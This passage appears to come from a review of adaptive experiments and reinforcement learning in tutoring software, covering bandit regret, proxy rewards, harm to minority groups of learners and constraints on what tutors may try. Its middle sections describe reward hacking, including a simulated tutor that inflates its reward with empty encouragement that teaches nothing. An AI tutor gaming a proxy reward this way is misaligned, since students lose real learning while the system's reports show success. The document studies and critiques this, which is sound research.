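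Students asked for help about 100,000 times. They got the next problem right 33.4% of the time with Thompson sampling and 33.1% with random selection. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. According to Schmucker and colleagues, Prihar and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear difference to too little data. The trial covered 2,923 questions and averaged 6.5 results for each piece of help, which gives a success rate of one third a margin of error of about 36 percentage points either way.

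The algorithm therefore had almost no evidence to guide its choices, so its students got help that was close to random, and any regret they incurred produced very little knowledge. In response, Prihar and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses features of the student, the problem and the help, so that evidence about one explanation can inform the choice of another. However, this algorithm needs enough students of each type, and tailoring the help to each type can slow the algorithm's learning further.

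*Adaptive Experiments Under Data Sparse Settings* uses simulations to show that a bandit algorithm's advantage shrinks quickly as versions are added. In one simulation, 1,000 students are assigned to ten versions, nine with a 50% success rate and one with a 60% success rate. Assigning students with equal probability loses an average of 90 correct answers compared with giving everyone the best version. Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm, still loses 65. A faster variant loses 47, but after a bad start it can permanently stop assigning the best version. In other simulations with only 30 students, Thompson sampling had little or no advantage over equal assignment.

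The same paper suggests a measure called lenient regret, which ignores any shortfall below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, giving a student a hint that works 57% of the time counts as no loss when the best hint works 60% of the time. This suits a teacher who needs a good hint but not necessarily the best one.

Learners have almost nothing to lose in trials of course emails. *Using Adaptive Experiments to Rapidly Help Students* (Zavaleta-Bernuy, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) tested four versions of a homework reminder over three weeks. About 19% of students clicked the link, and the versions' click rates were within two percentage points of each other, with no significant difference. The bandit algorithm still strongly favoured one version, though which one changed from week to week.

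Yanez, Liut and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Students' Engagement to Reminder Emails Through Multi-Armed Bandits*, tried three subject lines in a programming course that began with 1,119 students. Under Thompson sampling, the favoured line went out 3,217 times and the others 2,086 and 1,825 times, counting the opening weeks when assignment was random. The favoured line's open rate, 60.1%, was slightly lower than the other two, but the differences were not significant. The differences were larger among the 9,260 randomly assigned emails, but even if they were real, sending the best line every time would have led students to open only about 145 more of those emails.

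### When exploration stops being harmless

The CK-12 results support, up to a point, the view that trying out ordinary hints on students does them almost no harm. Experts had written all the help, the average piece of it was better than nothing, and each student got a new draw for every question, so hardly anyone could get the worst help every time. Three missed second tries over a term is a small loss compared with the benefit of better help for all later students.

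The claim is weaker for any single question. Across CK-12's biology questions, the best and worst options differed by an average of 23 points in second-try success. On the membrane protein question, 77% of students succeeded after reading a paragraph from the lesson, but only 26% did after reading definitions of key words, though both seemed like ordinary, sensible help.

A bad version can do more damage than this, especially if no person has read it. Suppose a tutor adds a hint that succeeds 30% of the time to a question whose usual hint succeeds 60% of the time. An A/B test needs about 40 students per hint to detect a difference this large, and the 40 who see the bad hint would give about 12 fewer correct answers. That loss is tolerable once, but if the tutor ran such a test on each of the roughly 10,000 questions in the CK-12 analysis, students would see bad hints 400,000 times and give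 about 120,000 fewer correct answers.

An agent that keeps inventing hints never finishes exploring. With a fixed set of versions, the regret of Thompson sampling, meaning the total loss from not always giving students the best version, grows only with the logarithm of the number of students, so the average loss per student shrinks toward zero. Each new version has to be tried on students, which adds new losses. The total then depends mainly on how many versions the agent tries and how bad the worst ones are, and a better rule for choosing among them can reduce it only to a limited extent.

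Regret as defined here also counts each choice separately, but in a long course one choice affects the next. Suppose five lessons build on one another, and a student who fails one cannot follow the next. If the better version of each lesson succeeds 90% of the time and the weaker one 80%, then 59% of students reach the end with the better versions and only 33% with the weaker ones, so a 10-point difference per lesson grows to 26 points over the course. Yanez and colleagues similarly warn that in computer science, where each topic builds on earlier ones, a bandit algorithm could send most students to a version that looks best at first but turns out to be the worst in the long run. The danger is greatest when the software assigns a student to one version for a whole term, because a student who gets the weaker version has no later assignments to offset it.

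The total number of correct answers also doesn't show which students lost them or when. A missed answer in October practice does a student little harm, since the topic will come up again, but just before a placement exam the student may not have time to make it up. In the weeks before such an exam, the tutor should use help already known to work and stop experimenting until after the exam.

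## When the measured reward is not learning

Most of the losses counted so far were wrong answers a few minutes after a hint, because that is what a tutor can measure. A system that improves by experimenting needs a result soon after each choice. Clicks, session length and the next answer are available almost at once. Lasting learning shows only on a test taken without the tutor weeks later, and that test may never be given. By then the student has seen hundreds of other hints and problems, so it is hard to tell which ones helped. Designers therefore reward a proxy, a substitute measure that they hope rises and falls with learning.

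Reward hacking occurs when a system, with or without intent, earns a high reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose. Suppose one hint nearly gives the answer away, and 80% of students who see it get the next answer right, but only 50% pass a test a week later. Another hint makes students work out the step themselves, and 60% get the next answer right but 65% pass the test. A bandit algorithm rewarded for correct next answers will shift students toward the first hint. Once nine in ten students get that hint, the average pass rate is 51.5%, compared with 57.5% if the tutor had kept assigning the two hints at random with equal probability. The algorithm only counts right and wrong next answers, so the mistake can't be detected from its data.

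### A simulated tutor that learned to encourage

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this behaviour in a simulated Python course with no real students. The course has 27 concepts, from variables to inheritance, and all but the first have prerequisites. At each step the tutor picks one of eight actions. Each action has a score for cognitive demand, which is how much thinking it requires: 0 for encouragement, 0.2 for a simple explanation, 0.3 for a hint, 0.4 for a detailed explanation, 0.5 for an example or a knowledge check, 0.8 for an exercise and 1 for a hard challenge. Encouragement raises the simulated student's engagement the most, by up to 0.8, but teaches nothing.

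The researchers compared four set-ups. The first rewarded the tutor for engagement alone, and the second for mastery alone. The third used a mixed reward, weighted 30% on engagement, 50% on mastery and 20% on choosing an action that suited the student's state. The fourth added constraints to the mixed reward. Each set-up taught struggling, average and advanced simulated students in 30 sessions of 150 interactions, for a total of 18,000 interactions across the four set-ups.

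There are four constraints. In the formulas, k(t) is the student's estimated mastery of a concept at step t, from 0 to 1, and d is the demand of an action. E and M are the engagement and mastery rewards earned so far, rescaled so that they can be compared.

| Constraint | What it requires | Formula | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | The tutor teaches a concept only when the student knows what it depends on | k(t) ≥ 0.5 for every prerequisite | Enforced |
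| Progress | Over any ten steps, mastery rises on the concepts the student is ready for but has not mastered | average of k(t+10) − k(t) ≥ 0.0023 | Only measured |
| Minimum demand | Over any ten steps, the actions ask for enough thinking | average of d ≥ 0.4 | Enforced |
| Engagement tied to mastery | Engagement reward does not run far ahead of mastery reward | E ≤ 1.2 × M | Only measured |

To score the tutors, Olukola and Rahimi devised a Reward Hacking Severity Index:

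index = (R / Rmax) × √((v₂² + v₃² + v₄²) / 3)

R is the tutor's total reward, and Rmax is the highest total in any set-up. The three v terms are the shares of the time that the tutor broke the progress, demand and engagement constraints. The index is high only if the tutor earns a lot of reward and breaks the constraints often. For example, the tutor with the mixed reward broke them 51.7%, 58.0% and 70.4% of the time, so the square root is 0.606. It earned 52% of Rmax, so its index is 0.317.

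| | Engagement reward | Mastery reward | Mixed reward | Mixed reward with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement, share of actions | 25.8% | 1.9% | 32.6% | 12.2% |
| Average demand | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Progress constraint broken | 53.8% | 25.0% | 51.7% | 21.4% |
| Demand constraint broken | 70.8% | 39.1% | 58.0% | 5.8% |
| Engagement constraint broken | 67.7% | 32.9% | 70.4% | 34.5% |
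| Severity index | 0.645 | 0.105 | 0.317 | 0.102 |

With half the weight on mastery, empty encouragement rose from 25.8% to 32.6% of actions. The 50% weight favors mastery less than it appears to, because the parts of the reward are in different units. Before applying the weights, the software multiplied engagement by 3 and mastery by 100. One encouragement could therefore earn 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72, while a typical mastery gain of 0.01 earned 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Ignoring the small suitability component, a teaching action with that mastery gain could beat encouragement only if it also raised engagement by about 0.24.

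This explains why the tutor kept giving encouragement under the mixed reward, but not why it did so more often than under engagement alone. That increase may be due to chance. When the researchers switched off the demand constraint but kept the mixed reward, the tutor sometimes chose a single action for 85–93% of a session. In one session it gave encouragement 133 times out of 150. One session like that adds three percentage points to the average over 30 sessions, so two or three would account for the whole increase.

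### How much the simulation shows

The last two columns give the soundest comparison because those tutors had the same reward. The constraints cut the index from 0.317 to 0.102. Part of this fall was guaranteed, because the index counts breaches of a constraint that the software enforced. But without the demand term, the index would still fall from about 0.32 to 0.12, so blocking low-demand actions also improved progress and kept engagement closer to mastery.

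The constrained tutor did no better overall than one with a plain mastery reward, which scored 0.105 on the index. Without the demand term, the mastery tutor comes out ahead, at about 0.09. Its index is hard to compare with the others, however, because each tutor's total seems to be in the units of its own reward. The mastery tutor's total of 47.5 matches its students' mastery gains, while the highest total, 148.8, is engagement. The rates of broken constraints are easier to interpret, and the two tutors differ clearly only on the demand constraint. The mastery tutor spent two-thirds of its actions explaining, and whether that counts as unsafe depends on where the demand limit is set. Olukola and Rahimi recalculated the index for 20 combinations of demand limit and window length, and the constrained tutor scored lower in 11 and the mastery tutor in nine.

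The simulated students did not reliably learn more under the constraints. Average mastery over the 27 concepts rose by 0.013 to 0.022 with the constraints and by 0.010 to 0.016 under the mixed reward alone, depending on the type of student. None of these differences was statistically significant, and those for struggling and average students have the opposite sign in the paper's appendix. No struggling student mastered a single concept in any set-up.

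In one ablation, the researchers removed the prerequisite rule to see what it contributed. The tutor then broke the demand constraint 60% of the time, which is puzzling because that constraint was still on. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the prerequisite rule had been forcing the tutor to vary its actions. But a constraint that the tutor can break that often is not being enforced in any useful sense, and a developer should want to know why before relying on it.

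The simulation's biggest assumption is that encouragement teaches nothing. Olukola and Rahimi chose this as a worst case and note that well-timed encouragement may keep a struggling student going. If it does, a minimum level of demand could hurt the students who most need a pause. The simulation establishes only that adding mastery to the reward may not stop a tutor from using an action that earns a high reward and teaches nothing.

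The good result for the mastery reward also may not carry over to a real tutor, because the simulator kept a mastery figure for every concept and could reward changes in it directly. A real tutor has to estimate mastery from answers, and it can raise the estimate without teaching anything, for instance by setting problems whose answers students can guess.

### Building the limits into training

In that simulation a filter blocked some actions, but the reward took no account of the limits. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, put the limits into the optimisation itself. The name stands for mastery-conditioned constrained policy optimization. The reward is engagement only. The software can never choose a concept whose prerequisites the student lacks, so the range of permitted actions grows as the student learns. The other three constraints become costs, each with a budget, and the software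 maximises

engagement − Σ λ × (cost − budget)

where each λ is a price on one of the costs. While a cost is over budget its price rises, and when the cost is under budget the price falls, though never below zero. The designer sets the budgets and does not have to guess how large a penalty will be enough.

A small example shows how MC-CPO differs from filtering. One action earns 1 and teaches nothing, and another earns 0.6 and teaches the concept. Software trained on the reward alone chose the first action 99.9% of the time. When the researchers blocked that action after training, the software earned almost nothing because it had never learned to choose the other. MC-CPO settled on the second action and earned 0.6. A real tutor could avoid the drop in reward from filtering more simply by returning to the ordinary lesson whenever the filter blocks something.

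In a simulated course with 25 concepts, MC-CPO reduced an unscaled form of the severity index from 70.5 to 39.2 and met all its budgets in eight of ten runs. Adding a mastery bonus to the reward, the more usual remedy, changed nothing. The index and the total reward were the same to two decimal places whether the bonus was weighted at 0.05 or at 5. Olukola and Rahimi attribute this to mastery rising too little at each step for the bonus to have an effect. The agreement across a hundredfold range of weights could also come from a bug in the code.

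The paper also reports tests using data from two real platforms, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and a Chinese mathematics tutor whose records form the XES3G5M dataset. The researchers took the map of concepts from each dataset but trained the software on simulated students, so the reported increases in learning of 18% and 54% are also simulated. MC-CPO met all its budgets in two of ten runs on the XES3G5M map and in none on the Junyi map, where its progress cost rose slightly. The results for unconstrained software on XES3G5M are identical to those from an earlier simulation with a different map, which suggests a mistake.

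One of Olukola and Rahimi's figures comes from real students. In 26.5% of the Junyi interactions they analysed, and 3.1% of those in XES3G5M, a student answered correctly without a recorded gain in mastery. They treat this as evidence that reward hacking already happens on real platforms. But on Junyi, a gain is recorded only when the platform moves the student up a level. Students who need several correct answers to move up will therefore give some without a recorded gain while learning normally, as will students revising something they have already mastered. The figure reflects how often the platform promotes students, and would be much the same if no software had been optimising anything.

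### Near and later outcomes with real students

The CK-12 records give firmer evidence that a substitute for learning can be misleading. Schmucker and colleagues found in these records that the best help for a second try was not always the best for the whole session. Where the two differ, a tutor rewarded only for second tries would choose the wrong help while its own statistics showed success. Whole-session results are also a substitute, because they do not show what students remember later.

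With language-model tutors, the reward is often a rating from another model. In the Dutch trial that switched between prompts, it was a score built from 14 features of each conversation. Chang and colleagues weighted each feature by its correlation with expert ratings of 138 conversations. Correcting or explaining a mistake got a weight of 0.436, while curiosity got −0.161. Sending more than three substantial messages got 0.315, about twice the 0.150 for showing understanding.

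Curious questions had a negative weight, so a student who asked a question beyond the task lowered the tutor's score. These questions may have coincided with low ratings for an incidental reason, such as the conversation drifting away from the exercise. The negative weight is harmless as a description of 138 conversations, but when used in a reward it favours prompts that make students ask fewer such questions. The trial does not report whether that happened.

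The trial did not measure learning directly, since students did not take a test before and after. The closest measures were whether students went on to do practice exercises the same day and how well they did on them.

| | Usual prompt | Router using its best prompt | Router exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations followed by practice | 19.6% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
| Practice answers correct | 71.4% | 75.3% | 64.3% |

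The exploring router sent the most students on to practice, and those students had the lowest accuracy. Neither the router's overall effect on practice nor the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, so this may be noise. It is still a reason not to treat the first row as a measure of success. Students who go on to practice are also a selected group, so a prompt that persuades weaker students to try the exercises could lower average accuracy while helping them.

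Chang and colleagues offer two other results in the router's favour. Conversations that led to practice had higher scores, 0.599 against 0.560. But the usual prompt tells the tutor to offer a practice button once a student seems to understand, and the score rewards signs of understanding, so practice and high scores would tend to occur together whether or not the tutoring had helped. Among longer conversations, those under the router were about three turns shorter, which Chang and colleagues call more efficient. Students may have understood sooner or given up sooner, and only a test could show which.

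### Choosing the reward and auditing it

Software that optimises a substitute for learning often succeeds in improving that substitute. *Where's the Reward?* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2019) reviewed 41 studies that tested teaching sequences found by reinforcement learning on real students. Two of the studies had aims other than learning, and both achieved them. A tutor reduced the time students spent on each problem, and an educational game increased the number of levels they completed, but neither result shows whether students learned more.

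Most of the other studies aimed to improve how much or how fast students learned. Over half of all the studies found a significant advantage for reinforcement learning, but the comparison was often easy to beat. Of the 24 studies that found a benefit, at least for weaker students, 17 compared the sequence chosen by reinforcement learning only with a random one or with others not known to work well.

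The review also explains why "reward mastery" is an incomplete instruction. A designer could reward the software each time its estimated probability that a student knows a skill passes 95%, or for each skill the student actually knows. The two rewards can lead to very different teaching, and the software can observe only the first.

In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson got around the delay while using a computer to teach German vocabulary. His model of memory classed each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. The reward counted only permanently learned words, as judged by a later test, and the model used a student's answers to predict which word to practise next. This works if the theory of forgetting is right. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill found that reinforcement learning was most successful in this kind of task, where it beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies.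 No comparable theory exists for topics that build on one another, as in most school mathematics, and no study of such topics showed a clear advantage for reinforcement learning over all the alternatives.

For such subjects the reward has to come from tests. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* describes a system by Bassen and colleagues whose reward was the student's test score after the course minus their score before it. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* reports that this system compared well with two other ways of assigning activities when learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout were considered together. Such a reward arrives only once per student, so the software learns slowly, and a test at the end of a course is still weak evidence of what the student will know a month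 later.

A developer who needs a faster signal should first check it against a delayed test taken without the tutor. The software should assign students to versions at random, and the version that does better on the fast measure should also do better on the delayed test. The fast measure in the invented example with two hints fails this check. A correlation across students is not enough, because able students tend to answer more questions and also score higher on tests, so the two measures will correlate even if a version that draws out more answers teaches nothing.

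Developers can find some faults without any test. Calculating how much reward each action typically earns after all the scaling would have exposed the 0.72 for an encouragement before the simulation began. By logging how often the tutor uses each action, a developer would also see it settling on one.

The check on learning needs repeating after the system goes live, because each update moves the tutor toward whatever the fast measure fails to capture. The simplest audit is to keep some students on the baseline policy, give a random sample from both groups the same delayed test, and leave the results out of the reward. Otherwise the tutor would begin to optimise for that test as well, and the test would no longer be an independent check. Detecting a loss of a tenth of a standard deviation with 80% power takes about 1,600 tested students in each group. A platform with a million users can test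 that many every term, but a single school would have to rely on a reward that someone else has already checked on similar students.

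## Harm to some groups of learners behind a good average

An audit that compares average test scores will miss a loss to a small group if the other students gain enough to offset it. Suppose 1,000 students use a tutor, and 100 of them are still learning the language it teaches in. A new hint explains a term with an idiom that most of those 100 do not know. The table shows how many students in each group get the next question right.

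| Hint | 900 fluent students | 100 language learners | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual hint for everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New hint for everyone | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| New hint for fluent students only | 60% | 50% | 59% |

If the software doesn't record who is fluent, it has only the data in the last column, and a bandit algorithm will eventually give nearly everyone the new hint. This would happen even if every language learner failed after reading that hint, because overall success would still be 54%. With a nine-to-one split, a one-point gain for the majority offsets a nine-point loss for the minority.

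The third row has the highest average, so a system can maximise the average without harming any group. It harms the minority when it cannot tell the groups apart, has too little data on the minority to learn what suits them, or uses a student model that is wrong about what they know.

### The same exercise in 247 courses

A version can help some students and hurt others. *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (2020) reports a test of this led by René Kizilcec, Justin Reich and Michael Yeomans. Over two and a half years, 269,169 students registered for 247 free online courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. A survey at the start of each course randomly gave students one of five short exercises or none. Some exercises asked students to plan their work or to choose someone who would hold them to it. The "value relevance" exercise asked them to pick values that mattered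 to them and write about how finishing the course reflected those values.

Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020) reports that in an earlier trial with 60,000 students, long-term planning raised completion by as much as 29% among committed students who were fluent in English. Stanford News (2017) reported that an affirmation exercise had raised completion in less-developed countries from 17% to 41%. At the larger scale, average effects shrank by an order of magnitude, and no exercise significantly raised overall completion. Planning made students more active for only the first few weeks.

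The value-relevance exercise raised completion by almost 3% among students in less-developed countries, but only in courses where those students had been finishing much less often than others. Harvard Gazette reports that the effect was reversed in some courses without that gap. The earlier affirmation exercise had also slightly lowered completion among students in developed countries in one class. These trials did find harm, though they measured course completion and not learning.

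Kizilcec and colleagues then used machine learning to choose the exercise for each student, basing the second year's assignments on the first year's results. Its choices did no better than random assignment or no exercise. The algorithms were also poor at predicting which courses would have a gap between countries. A likely reason is that the outcome depended on a feature of the course, and the trial had only 247 courses to learn from, despite its 269,169 students. A tutoring agent that tries a hint on thousands of students in one school has a sample of one for learning how schools differ. Reich made a similar point in Young (2020), *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and 'Deflating' — Result*, saying that researchers who find something that works in one place should ask what they would need to change for it to work elsewhere.

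Ordinary teaching programmes can cause the same kind of harm. IÉSEG's *Educational interventions in developing countries and the children left behind* describes research by the economist Juan Muñoz-Morales and co-authors, who found that policies designed to raise average skills can make some children learn less.

### A maths tutor that may have helped the weakest students

Ruan and colleagues reported a more hopeful pattern for their tutor, which taught children about volume. The tutor had no clear advantage over the control lesson on average, but the 41 children who started with 0 to 2 correct answers out of 8 gained 2.02 points with it, compared with 0.84 points for all the children who used it. The researchers then froze a version of the policy and tried it on new children from lower-income areas. The seven lowest scorers in that group gained 2.29 points.

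Children with low scores have the most room to improve, so they should be compared with low scorers in the control group. That group had only about 14 children in the first study and five in the second. The difference in the second study was statistically significant before correcting for the number of groups tested but not after, and no other subgroup difference was significant. The control lesson also had no guide or hints, so any benefit may have come from having help at all rather than from how the software chose it.

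Ruan and colleagues suggest that the tutor may help the weakest students without harming the others. They found no significant loss in any group, but they had too few children to have much chance of detecting one. If scores within a group varied as much as in the whole first study, detecting a loss of half a test item with 80% power would take about 160 children from that group in each condition, and the entire control group had 68. The reward also gave the software almost no incentive to avoid such a loss, because it ignored items on which a child got worse. For a child who began with a perfect score, the test part of the reward was the same whether the score stayed level or fell.

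Other studies disagree about who gains, so a developer can't assume that the weakest students will gain the most or the least. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the largest gains among beginners in a Python course in Taipei, and no clear effect for students who already knew some Python. But a meta-analysis by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, cited in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, found automated tutors less effective for lower-performing students than for higher-performing ones. At CK-12, Schmucker and colleagues found that individual differences in what helped were mostly small.

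### What personal data buys and costs

A contextual bandit is a bandit algorithm that also uses student characteristics, such as earlier results, to learn what works for whom. Li, Yee and colleagues (2023), in *Getting too personal(ized)*, simulated classes of up to 1,000 students to find out when this helps. In the simplest case, one version succeeded 60% of the time and the other 40%, for everyone. In another case, these rates were swapped for one group. The algorithm used one to ten yes-or-no characteristics, at most one of which made a difference.

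When the same version was best for everyone, the algorithm took longer to find it if it used personal data. In a class of 250 students, 5 to 6 percentage points fewer got the better version than with a plain bandit. If the versions have success rates of 60% and 40%, that means about three fewer correct answers across the class. When the best version differed between equally large groups, personal data raised the share of students who got their best version by 27 percentage points, or about 14 more correct answers. On these figures, including student characteristics improves results on average if there is at least an 18% chance that one of them changes which version is best.

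That calculation concerns the average student. The results differ when the group with the opposite need makes up only a tenth of the class, or about 25 of 250 students. The plain bandit, a standard algorithm, gave those students their better version just 15% of the time. Their success rate was therefore about 43%, compared with 50% if the software had flipped a coin for each student. The class average still rose to nearly 56%, the same pattern as in the opening table.

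Giving the algorithm the one characteristic that mattered raised the share of minority students who got their better version from 15% to 57%. Their success rate was then about 51%, barely better than assigning versions by coin flip, because 25 students are too few to learn much from. Adding four irrelevant characteristics lowered the share to slightly less than half. Using personal data removed most of the harm the plain bandit did to these students, but gave them hardly any of the majority's benefit.

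Irrelevant characteristics also led the algorithm to treat similar students differently. Li, Yee and colleagues compared students who differed only in ways that had no effect on their results. After 250 students, the largest difference in their chances of getting a particular version averaged 10 to 16 percentage points with two characteristics and 64 to 87 points with ten. A student might get the weaker explanation because of which prerequisite course they took, even though the course didn't affect which explanation helped them more.

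The researchers also replayed two past experiments from ASSISTments, grouping students into quarters by their earlier success. In one, with 320 students, the version that got more students overall to finish their homework worked less well for the top quarter, which had only 38 students. Using earlier success raised that quarter's completion rate by about 4 points and lowered the overall rate by less than half a point. When the researchers measured whether students finished quickly, personal data helped all four quarters, because the two versions looked almost equal overall but differed clearly within most quarters.

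These replays probably overstate the benefits of personalisation. Li, Yee and colleagues picked experiments in which the effects seemed to vary between quarters, and with 38 students split between two versions, each version had only about 19. Some of the variation may have been due to chance, but the replay treated all of it as real.

### A student model that fits one group badly

A tutor can also fail a group by moving on from a skill too soon, even when every version of the tutor works equally well for everyone. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated slow learners, who pick up a skill with probability 0.05 at each attempt, and fast learners, who do so with probability 0.3. They fitted one Bayesian knowledge tracing model to a mixture of the two and got a learning rate of 0.096, nearly twice the true rate for slow learners. The model therefore credits slow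 learners with learning too readily. A student who answers everything correctly from the start reaches the usual 95% mastery threshold after four answers under the shared model, but after five under a model for slow learners.

| How the tutor decides to move on | Slow learners without the skill | Fast learners without the skill | Unneeded problems, slow | Unneeded problems, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
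| One shared model | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| The correct model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The gap under the shared model is small in absolute terms, since a designer who sets a 95% threshold has already accepted that up to 5% of students will move on without the skill. Adaptive practice is also much fairer than giving everyone the same number of problems, which would take about 46 unneeded problems per student to shrink the gap to the same size. A stricter rule, such as five correct answers in a row, nearly closes the gap but gives each student about ten unneeded problems per skill.

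Fitting a separate model to each group works only if the model describes learning correctly. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated students who improved gradually, which Bayesian knowledge tracing does not allow for. With a shared model, slow learners were moved on when they could answer 49% of problems correctly, and fast learners at 60%. Separate models lowered those figures to 45% and 56%, so both groups were worse off and the gap was just as wide. Corbett and Anderson, who introduced knowledge tracing, had earlier found a similar problem with real students. They adjusted the model's parameters to each student's error rate, but lower-performing students still tended to score lower on later tests, even though the model predicted that nearly everyone had mastered the material.

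A tutoring system can teach one group much less than another even when its model predicts equally well for both. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) shows this with two simulated groups and one shared model. Accuracy, measured by how often the model rates a correct answer as more likely than a wrong one, was 67% for both groups, so an audit of predictions would find no bias. Yet one group learned 29% of the 20 skills and the other 75%. The model assumed that students learn very quickly, and it gave both groups about three exercises per skill. To learn 96% of the skills, the first group needed about 15 exercises per skill and the second about five.

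### Finding the harm without adding to it

Without a record of which students belong to which group, a developer cannot compare the groups' results. Even with that record, small groups take a long time to check. Telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes about 390 students per hint, so a trial comparing two hints within a group must enrol about 7,800 students if the group makes up a tenth of users, and 78,000 if it makes up a hundredth. The overlap between groups, such as girls who are also new to the language, quickly becomes that small. Zambrano and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers can only truly assess a model on the data they have. A system that passes every check may therefore still fail students whose group was missing from the data.

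The records needed for these checks, such as home language, disability and family income, can compromise students' privacy. In Ruan and colleagues' second study, the two features that most influenced the policy were the child's pretest score and score on a maths anxiety survey, and the anxiety score is sensitive information to store about a nine-year-old. Using such data in the policy can also produce the arbitrary differences in treatment that Li, Yee and colleagues found. They advise designers to include only characteristics that past evidence suggests will matter, and to add more as data accumulate. This is sensible for earlier test results, which most platforms already hold, but there is often no past evidence for small groups, and the 247-course trial gives reason to doubt that evidence from one course will hold in another.

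A developer could instead keep group records away from the tutor and use them only for audits. The tutor then cannot treat students differently because of an irrelevant characteristic, but it also cannot give students in a minority group the version that suits them. If an audit finds that a version harms a group, a person has to withdraw it or write an alternative. Developers can also limit the harm to each group when they train the policy, for example with the RobinHood algorithm, but they still need to know who is in each group and have enough data on that group.

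Tschiatschek and colleagues avoid group records. Their model starts by treating each student as equally likely to be a slow or a fast learner, then revises those odds with every answer. In simulations, both groups had learned 97% of the material after 20 skills, with almost the same number of exercises as under the correct model for each group. The model also worked fairly well for simulated students who learned at a speed in between. But the simulated students learned exactly as knowledge tracing assumes, and each learned every skill at the same rate, whereas a real student may be quick at algebra and slow at geometry. The model also would not show whether deaf students, for example, were losing out for a reason unrelated to speed.

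It also takes time to infer a student's needs from their answers, and a new student hasn't answered anything yet. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to choose a policy for someone with no earlier data. When a group is too small to test, the cautious choice is to keep its students on the baseline policy. But they then miss any improvements the experiment finds, and the school still has to know which students belong to the group.

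## Limits on what the system may try

A developer can let the system experiment but limit the actions it can choose from, instead of keeping students on the baseline policy. The limit protects the first student as well as later ones, because the software checks each action before the student sees it and needs no data on past harm.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What the software checks before acting |
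|---|---|
| Reviewed versions | Has a person written or approved this hint or problem? |
| Prerequisites | Does the student know what this topic depends on? |
| Frequency | Has the tutor used this kind of action too often, or too rarely? |
| Fallback | Is the software sure enough to choose? If not, a teacher or a fixed sequence takes over. |

Each check has a weakness. Reviewers can catch a false rule but may miss a hint that doesn't help. CK-12's experts missed one such hint about membrane proteins. A prerequisite check relies on an estimate of what the student knows, so a student who pastes in answers from a chatbot will pass it. A frequency limit is the same for all students, even if some need an action more often than others.

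Fallback works only if the software can measure its own uncertainty and someone or something can take over. A teacher can step in during a lesson but not when a student is doing homework late at night, so a tutor for home use also needs a fixed sequence to fall back on. None of the classroom trials below tested this kind of limit.

### An activity graph in eleven primary schools

Clement and colleagues built their tutor around a graph of prerequisites. The tutor taught seven- and eight-year-olds to handle money through four types of exercise: buying one object, buying two, giving change for one, and giving change for two. Each type had several levels of difficulty.

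An expert first draws the graph, which shows which exercises must come before others. The simpler of the tutor's two algorithms, ZPDES, then works through these steps for each child:

1. It measures recent progress, r, on an exercise as the success rate over the latest few attempts minus the rate over the same number of attempts before them. A child who got one of four right and then three of four has made progress of 0.5.
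2. It updates the exercise's score, w, to βw + ηr. The constants β and η determine how fast old results fade. An exercise that the child always gets right, or always gets wrong, shows no progress, so its score drifts toward zero.
3. It draws the next exercise from those currently open. If n exercises are open, each has probability (1 − γ) × (its share of the total score) + γ/n, where γ is the rate of exploration.
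4. It opens a harder level once the child's success rate passes a threshold and the easiest open level brings clearly less progress than the next one. The easiest level then closes.
5. If an exercise brings no progress, it can open a different type of exercise and close a harder one for a while.

The second algorithm, RiARiT, opens exercises based on estimates of the child's skills, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Exercises on giving change for one object open when the estimates reach 0.3 for handling money, 0.2 for adding whole numbers and 0.3 for splitting whole numbers into tens and units.

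About 400 children in 11 schools around Bordeaux took part in the trial. The researchers divided each class into four groups. One group did not use the software, and the other three each spent 40 minutes with ZPDES, RiARiT or an expert's fixed sequence. The table shows the average level the children reached.

| Exercise | Expert's sequence | RiARiT | ZPDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying one object | 5.42 | 4.47 | 2.79 |
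| Giving change for one object | 1.66 | 1.74 | 2.01 |
| Buying two objects | 1.41 | 1.77 | 1.83 |
| Giving change for two objects | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.05 |

Children using the algorithms got further on the later types of exercise but less far on the first. No child using ZPDES completed the top level of the exercises on buying one object, compared with 75% of those following the expert's sequence, because the algorithm had found faster progress in other exercises. A teacher who wanted every child to reach that level would have had to set a minimum amount of practice at it.

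These levels partly reflect what the software offered, because children could only complete the exercises it showed them. The researchers also tested the children a few days before and after the session, and those who had used the software improved more than those who had not. But the published test results combine the three software groups. The trial therefore supports using the game over not using it, but does not show whether either algorithm taught more than the expert's sequence.

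### Worked examples in a logic tutor

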